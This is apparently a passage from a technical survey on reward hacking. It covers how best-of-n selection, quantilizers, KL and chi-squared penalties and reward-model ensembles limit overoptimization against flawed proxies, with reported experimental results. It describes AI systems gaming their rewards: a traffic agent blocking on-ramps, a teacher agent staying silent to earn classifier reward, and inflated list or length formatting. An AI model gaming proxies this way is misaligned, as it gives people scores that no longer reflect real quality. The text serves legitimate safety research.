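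In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested repeated selection on simulated robot arms. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed N short action sequences, a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. This process could repeat up to 40 times in an episode. The researchers then corrupted the scoring simulator, either by adding errors of about 10 centimetres to its predicted object positions or by making the arm in it respond too weakly or too strongly.

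Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, the arm finished safely in 43.8% of episodes with one candidate and 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, 75 candidates gave 49.8%. The errors therefore removed about half of the benefit but did not make search harmful on average, even though the worst-case factor for 75 candidates and 40 choices is about 10^75. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, however, with an arm model that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues selected these cases because they showed the effect, and with 50 episodes per setting, the drop amounts to six episodes.

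Their results for individual decisions are more worrying. When they accepted only actions the simulator predicted to be safe, the number of decisions in which the chosen action was actually unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. No filter that relies on the same simulator can catch these actions. Compared with taking the top-scoring of the same 75 candidates, soft best-of-n at a well-chosen temperature raised safe completion by four to five points for the two errors in the arm's response, but by only about one point for the position errors.

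### The first careful measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

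One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it chose an answer about a tornado that stirs up debris, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it chose an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single question can therefore rise and fall several times as the number of draws grows, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

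Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set the initial model's average gold reward to zero. The averages fit these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β are positive and depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

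Both formulas have a single peak, and a little calculus gives its position and how quickly the gain disappears beyond it.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the gain left at twice the peak's KL | 83% | 92% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

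For best-of-n, the decline past the peak is very gradual when measured in draws. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, using two or three times that many would make little difference. A developer would need about 8,000 draws to lose 17% of the peak gain and about 24 million to lose all of it.

Larger proxies did better, with β falling smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. More data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons no proxy did much better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not help, whereas four times as many different comparisons helped a lot. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had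 expected a larger model to exploit the proxy faster.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much optimization pressure different methods apply. A model can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, and small, well-aimed changes can matter a great deal. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

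They also tried adding a KL penalty to the reward during reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, so it helped no more than stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. They note that if values were normally distributed with independent normal errors, gold reward would keep rising, so something else must cause the fall. In their example, a proxy learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and is then applied to answers far longer than any in its training data. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately. The gold model also differs from real human judgement, and the experiment leaves out the errors people make when they compare answers.

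### When a peak must exist

The formulas describe averages for particular reward models. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tried to prove when a peak in true reward must appear in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u and write r(u) for the true reward at that percentile. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then the average of r(u) under the density n·u^(n−1).

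In one toy example, the true reward r(u) depends on an option's proxy percentile u, written as a fraction from 0 to 1. It is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u) and scaled so that its highest value is 1. The true reward rises with the proxy until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. If the draw with the highest proxy score is always chosen, the expected true reward is 0.19 with one draw and peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws. It falls to 0.27 with 100 draws and 0.03 with 1,000.

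As n grows, the winner moves toward the top percentile, so enough draws will always do harm if the true reward r(u) is falling near u = 1, and further draws will eventually help if it is rising there. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, since the list includes steady improvement.

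The theorem also wrongly states that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose answers are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and bad everywhere else. The chance of returning a good answer rises from 40% with one draw to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 50, rises to 68% with 2,000 and falls to 1% with 50,000. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim holds if r(u) has a single peak, which is plausible for an average over many prompts but less so for a single riddle.

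To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues set the slope of expected true reward with respect to n to zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The HedgeTune algorithm estimates this integral from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, then solves for n. In the toy example, the solution is n = 12.5. The developer needs true scores only once, for calibration, and they could come from a slower and better judge. But the sample has to include answers near the top of the proxy's ranking, because best-of-n will select from there. If there are several turning points, the equation has several solutions, and the algorithm may find the wrong one.

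Best-of-Poisson sampling draws 1 + k answers, where k is a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The mean μ can vary continuously, whereas n in best-of-n must be a whole number. When the scores are percentiles, the resulting distribution is almost exactly an exponential tilt of the original model's distribution. For the same average percentile, its KL divergence from the original exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. Developers can therefore approximate tilts of different strengths without training a new model for each. Best-of-Poisson still overoptimizes if μ is too large.

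In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, then used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In many runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. The fall was more pronounced when they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, and more common with less training data. With some proxies, true reward fell as soon as n exceeded 1, and with others it stayed flat or declined before rising at large n. Where there was a peak, true reward under soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached it and then stayed nearly level as n grew.

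### How the amount of data limits useful search

A developer without true scores might still want a rule for how far to search. Aouad and colleagues derive one from the number of comparisons, M, that trained the reward model. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

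σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

over the reference model. The budget limits the gain because choosing well among many normal draws takes divergence. The data limit it because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. They also construct a procedure that achieves a gain of the same form, but with log(p√M) in place of log(pM).

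The KL divergence K should therefore grow like log(pM). For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so n should grow at most in proportion to M, and perhaps only in proportion to its square root. Ten times as many comparisons would justify between three and ten times as many draws. The returns are small in either case, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only a quarter. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar answers, but a real reward model generalizes between them, so the rule is better for judging how fast n should grow than for calculating a particular n.

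To test the law, they sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had the 70-billion-parameter gold model compare 300,000 pairs of them. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so for this proxy the data support slow growth but not specifically the square root. For the larger proxies, the square root did fit best. The pattern held when they replaced best-of-n with an exponential tilt and when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

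In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the gain flattens but never falls, because the proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so raising it always raises the expected gold reward. Raising a trained reward model's score may not do so, and they warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization. Their fits use only the highest point of each curve, so a developer can use the law to estimate roughly where the gains run out, but not how much gold reward is lost by searching beyond that point.

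### How often a larger search does harm

The broadest evidence comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks whose answers a computer can check. For all four reward models in their main table, accuracy over all the problems was 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points higher at 8,192 draws than at 32. Accuracy with the best reward model went from 33.5% to 39.5%.

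On the problems where more draws hurt, accuracy fell further, by 7 to 13 points over the same range. With one reward model, it went from 15.8% at 32 draws to 15.1% at 1,024 and 3.7% at 8,192. Selecting problems because they show a decline exaggerates its size, but the pattern means that accuracy can fall sharply on some problems while the average rises.

Yano and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. If correct answers score higher on average, a few draws help. If incorrect answers have more widely spread scores, the very highest scores eventually belong to them. With normally distributed scores, incorrect answers catch up at around

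n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for incorrect ones. About 71% of the cases they studied met the conditions for an eventual fall, but n* is often too large to matter. With one reward model's average figures for Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, it is about 280. With the same reward model's figures for the older Pythia 12B on harder mathematics, n* has nearly 50 digits.

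One remedy is to estimate n* from the scores alone and stop drawing when the search reaches it. In searches of up to 8,192 draws, this cut the number of draws by between a fifth and a third and changed overall accuracy by less than a point. On problems where search did harm, it recovered only part of the losses. Other methods change the scores instead of n, as in the pessimistic version of best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

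In these experiments, a larger n usually raised average quality by a few points or left it about the same. Average quality fell mainly with reward models that were small or trained on few or noisy comparisons, and in Gao and colleagues' fits it fell slowly. Quality can also collapse suddenly, as it did between 512 and 2,048 candidates in the verifier experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the loss over that range would be less than 2% of the gain.

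Output quality would collapse as n grows if a rare class of bad outputs outscored every good one. If one answer in a thousand is of this kind, best-of-10 returns one 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, best-of-1,000 about 63% and best-of-5,000 more than 99%. A developer who tests with ten draws and deploys with a thousand would probably miss the problem. Testing with the same n as in deployment is more reliable. For an agent that selects at every step, this means testing whole runs.

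## Keeping the optimizer close to a reference distribution

Best-of-n limits harm as a side effect, since it can make an output at most n times as likely. Designers can also limit harm on purpose by picking a reference distribution they trust and restricting how far the optimizer may move from it to gain proxy score. These restrictions measure distance in different ways, and the choice of measure matters most when bad outputs are rare and have high proxy scores.

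### One toy case under every rule

In a toy case from Dandapanthula and colleagues, one output in 1,000 is bad and worth −1, yet it scores one point higher than the good output.

| Rule | Chance of a bad output | KL divergence (nats) | Most it can multiply any output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 0.34 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.37 | 100 |
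| Exponential tilt, β = 5 | 13% | 0.51 | 148 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 10 | 96% | 6.4 | 22,026 |
| Argmax | 100% | 6.9 | No limit |

All the bad outputs are in the quantilizer's top 1%. They make up a tenth of it, and good outputs make up the rest. Best-of-100 and the quantilizer diverge so little from the reference distribution because nearly all outputs tie in score.

Best-of-100 and the quantilizer depend only on the order of the scores, while a tilt also depends on their size. If the bad outputs scored 3 points instead of 1, best-of-100 and the quantilizer would return them just as often as before, but the tilt with β = 5 would return one 99.97% of the time. If they scored only 0.1 points, the quantilizer would still return one 10% of the time, but the tilt would do so less than 0.2% of the time. A tilt therefore handles many small errors better than the other two methods, but handles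 a few large errors worse.

### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Her main result concerns harms that the proxy leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of an action under the reference distribution and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. A quantilizer gives each action a probability of at most D(a)/q, so multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

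expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under D

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that a quantilizer drawing from the top 10% of a reference distribution has at most ten times that distribution's expected loss, and one drawing from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if the designer does not know what the hidden loss is. The toy case reaches the hundredfold bound, with expected loss from bad outputs rising from 0.001 to 0.1, because the scorer puts every harmful output at the top.

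Taylor also proved that no other rule that satisfies this bound for every possible hidden cost gets a higher expected score. The hidden cost could fall entirely on any single action, so such a rule cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. The best rule raises the highest-scoring actions to this limit, in order, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

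The bound is useful only if the reference distribution is safe. *Embedded Agency* compares the distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely fine. It then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If people cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause it once in 10,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on the size of the disaster and the number of decisions.

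The bound covers only a single choice, and increases in probability can compound over repeated choices, as they do with best-of-n. Suppose a program buys or sells one share each minute, and the reference distribution gives each option a probability of one half. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can then always produce one particular sequence of 20 trades, which has about a one-in-a-million chance under the reference distribution.

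MIRI points out one advantage of a quantilizer over an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold. That agent might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would easily clear the threshold, but a quantilizer will seldom build one if people seldom do.

### Hidden benefits and three small tests

Taylor's bound assumes that the hidden part of the objective can only lower the true value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true objective as *V* = *U* + *I*, where *U* is the part the designer specified and *I* is the part left out. He assumes that the people whose behaviour forms the reference distribution do acceptably on *I* on average. If *I* has a ceiling, quantilizers give the best guaranteed performance. If *I* has a floor but no ceiling, either argmax or imitation has a better guarantee. If *I* has neither, only imitation has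 any guarantee.

A ceiling matters because hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of ordinary actions carry a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half carry a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so the reference distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, every quantilizer with q at or below one half returns only harmful actions.

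Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. A car between two hills was rewarded for being far to the right, although the real aim was to finish quickly. A one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the aim was to hop. A pinball player was rewarded with the game's score, although the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, agents that maximized the proxy got high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers did better.

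Quantilizers did less well against imitation. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than a network trained to copy all the recorded behaviour, and quantilizers with a larger q did about as well as that network. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. Pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers were approximations, because Carey could not sample from the reference distribution itself and instead trained networks on the best-scoring recordings.

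### KL penalties and heavy tails

Language-model developers usually apply a softer restriction by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. The ideal result is an exponential tilt of the reference distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula by treating the reference distribution as a prior and the reward as evidence. Scoring one output δ points above another then multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(βδ). In the toy case with β = 10, the scorer's one-point mistake counts as evidence of 22,026 to 1 for the bad outputs, which outweighs the prior odds of 999 to 1 against them.

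The scores in the toy case have a limited range, so an optimal policy exists for any β. With heavy-tailed scores, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, so the average score is 1.5. A policy could behave like the reference model except that, one time in 100, it returns an output scoring above 1,000. Its average score would be about 16.5, and its KL divergence would be 0.15 nats. A policy that instead returned an output scoring above a million one time in 100,000 would have the same average score, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

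Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy meets both. Such a policy alters only a tiny share of the outputs, so if the extreme scores come from error, the true objective barely changes.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow under an ordinary KL penalty. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is very large, the agent can then let the quality of its ordinary answers drop in order to make its rare exploits more extreme. A bounded reward would prevent this but can create another error. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a capped reward has no incentive to pursue enormous gains or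 avoid enormous losses.

The result is much better if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V. With U = V + X, the tilt splits into exp(βV) · exp(βX), so it selects for V exactly as a tilt on the true objective would. The only harm from the error is the extra KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

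Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting for high U gives high V unless the errors are also independent of V. In one of their counterexamples, V is standard normal. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors average zero at every level of V, yet as the threshold on U rises, the average V of the options that pass it goes to 0. Only ordinary options can get a very high score by luck, so they eventually outnumber the excellent ones among those that pass.

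Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on the small language model Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed.

Because random samples rarely reach the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings that score highly under Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward for a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model. A stronger search might still find a better trade-off. Errors in real reward models also probably depend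 on quality, which would explain why Kwa and colleagues found light tails while Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, with or without a KL penalty.

### When the reference is a learned imitation

Developers who trust a group of careful people cannot compute a policy's divergence from those people, so they compute its divergence from a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. If the people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%, a policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

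Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the people will behave as they always have until some simple event that has never happened before, and will maximize the proxy from then on. Recordings from before the event fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the hypothesis that the people will never change, so the relative weight of the two depends only on how much longer the first one's description is. If the addition takes 100 bits, an agent can wait for the event and then switch to near-maximal proxy reward while adding at most about 69 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues afterwards.

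More recordings hardly help. They make the simplest unprecedented event more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof applies to an imitator that nobody could build, so experiments are needed to show how far the result applies to real networks.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The untuned Mixtral model played the student and was also the reference. The researchers limited the KL divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

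With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more of them. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently.

A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent like this in even that small a share of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. When the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untuned model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were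 about as common at 10 nats and more common at 20. The divergence per token was lower than in the shorter conversations, so developers who monitor only that number could miss the change.

A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment did not test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. But it did show that a policy can use a modest budget to reach behaviour that is probably very rare in the reference model's training data.

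Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference distribution. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. With high probability, the imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

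### Measuring where the agent ends up

KL penalties usually compare the probabilities of actions, but small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that doses insulin for people with diabetes, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy stays close to the reference policy's actions, but over time the patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

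Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ‖μ_ref) = E_μ[ μ/μ_ref − 1 ]

If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, the term inside the average is 999, while the corresponding term in KL is log 1000, or about 6.9.

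They define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let G be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ ( G − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

also in standard deviations. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.25. The designer can check this without observing the true reward, given an estimate of r. The theorem does not promise that any policy with a positive guarantee exists.

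G can be at most √χ², and the bound guarantees an improvement only if G is more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. For a single choice with normally distributed scores, G is 80% of the maximum for a quantilizer that keeps the top half of outputs, 58% for one that keeps the top 10%, and 27% for one that keeps the top 1%. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only when r is above 0.60, 0.81 and 0.96 respectively, so stronger selection requires a higher r.

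Laidlaw and colleagues tried the idea on five tasks. They trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, used it to estimate the divergence, and subtracted a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. The table gives the true reward in each case, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No restriction | KL over actions | χ² over states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
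|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

Unrestricted optimization did much worse than the reference policy on every task. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy on all five tasks, but on the pandemic task it closed only about a tenth of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward.

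Much of the improvement seems to come from comparing visited states instead of actions. On insulin dosing, a KL penalty over visited states and actions reached −48.9, almost as good as the chi-squared penalty. For a chatbot that gives one answer, comparing visited states is equivalent to comparing actions, and the chi-squared penalty's advantage there was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

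These figures are medians over five runs at the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer could not do that, although chi-squared penalties on visited states also worked over a wider range of strengths. In theory, the right strength is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), which again requires an estimate of r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases another training method on the same definition of a proxy.

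The chi-squared divergence also works in the heavy-tailed example. Going from the policy that targets scores above 1,000 to the one that targets scores above a million cuts KL about 500-fold but raises chi-squared from about 100,000 to about 100 million. If the scores have finite variance under the reference model, a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward.

### How strict each limit is, and what it costs

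Suppose a designer sets four limits on distance from the reference distribution, each allowing bad outputs up to 10% of the time in the toy case, where their reference probability is one in 1,000. The table shows the highest probability of a bad output under each limit if bad outputs were rarer in the reference distribution. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event.

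| Limit on | Bad outputs start at 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence | 10% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 10% | 0.3% | 3 in a million |
| How much likelier any output can become (quantilizer, best-of-n) | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

A limit on total variation distance protects no better when bad outputs are rarer in the reference distribution. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions the proxy rates highest gain probability, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A KL limit protects slightly better as bad outputs get rarer, and a limit on how much likelier each output can become protects in proportion to their rarity.

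The stricter limits also allow a smaller gain in the proxy score. With normally distributed scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and raises the average score by 2.7 standard deviations. A tilt with the same divergence raises it by 3.0, but makes an output six standard deviations above the average about 800,000 times as likely as under the reference distribution, compared with 100 times for the quantilizer.

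Any limit of this kind restricts unprecedented successes as well as unprecedented disasters. If the reference model solves some hard problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues accept that their proposal leads at best to "decently-superhuman performance". Cross and colleagues, whose catastrophe theorems concern agents with unlimited optimizing power, still prefer designs such as quantilizers to relying on training alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that general restrictions of this sort will reduce performance too much. It describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon as more promising, because such training leaves short-term performance intact. Dandapanthula and colleagues use expert labels to correct the scorer on the rare outputs that optimization would favour, without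 reducing the optimization pressure.

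## Lowering scores where the reward model is unreliable

A designer can keep the argmax and lower the least reliable scores, instead of limiting how far the optimizer moves from a reference distribution. Pessimistic agents that learn from fixed data do this, and they come close to the best option that the data covers well, as long as each penalty is at least as large as the error in the score. Such a penalty is hard to find for language models because an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score with no estimate of its error.

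### Asking several reward models

One way to estimate the error is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. They then tried optimizing the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

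Suppose one answer scores 1 with all five models, while another scores 3 with four of them and −2 with the fifth. The second answer has the higher mean (2 against 1), but the first has the higher minimum (1 against −2). The first also ranks higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which lowers the second answer's score from 2 to 0 and leaves the first's at 1.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If r is the score from one member of the ensemble, the combined score is

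−τ · log( average of exp(−r/τ) )

A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ near zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. For the second answer, the formula gives 1.78 at τ = 10, −0.42 at τ = 1 and −1.84 at τ = 0.1. Subtracting the variance divided by 2τ instead would give −18 at τ = 0.1, far below any of the five models' scores. This penalty also relies on a poor estimate, since the variance measured from five models is typically off by about 71%.

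Coste and colleagues tested the rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 draws. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels, to imitate how often human raters disagree. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

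Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but removing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the agent optimized their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. That penalty evidently kept the agent away from answers that only some of the models overrated.

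### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human raters. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

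Ensembles helped most when their members came from different pretraining runs. In summarizing forum posts, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single reward model. These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may have shared some of the errors, but a separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices. Using the members' minimum score generally did worse here than using their mean. Hahami and colleagues point out that the minimum ignores every score but the lowest, which can hurt when the ensemble is small or its members are alike.

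Reinforcement learning produced answers that every reward model in the ensemble overrated. About 50% of the helpful assistant's answers were written as lists, up from about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The ensemble missed these errors because its members shared them. Write the score from member i as V + S + Xᵢ, where S is an error that all the members share and Xᵢ is that member's own error. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels both V and S, so the disagreement between them gives no information about S. The penalty doesn't help with the individual errors either if they have the same spread for every answer. With independent standard normal errors, for example, the minimum of five scores is on average 1.16 below V + S for every answer. The penalty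 helps only when the members disagree more about the answers they overrate.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same direction. Human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models apparently kept scoring longer summaries higher, even at lengths the raters had never seen.

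Later work has tried to improve the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares how the design and training of reward models affect the quality of these estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to give a range of scores, then adjusts the width of the range on held-out data so that it covers the right score at a known rate. Such guarantees usually depend on new answers resembling the held-out ones, and optimization tends to make them differ.

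### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

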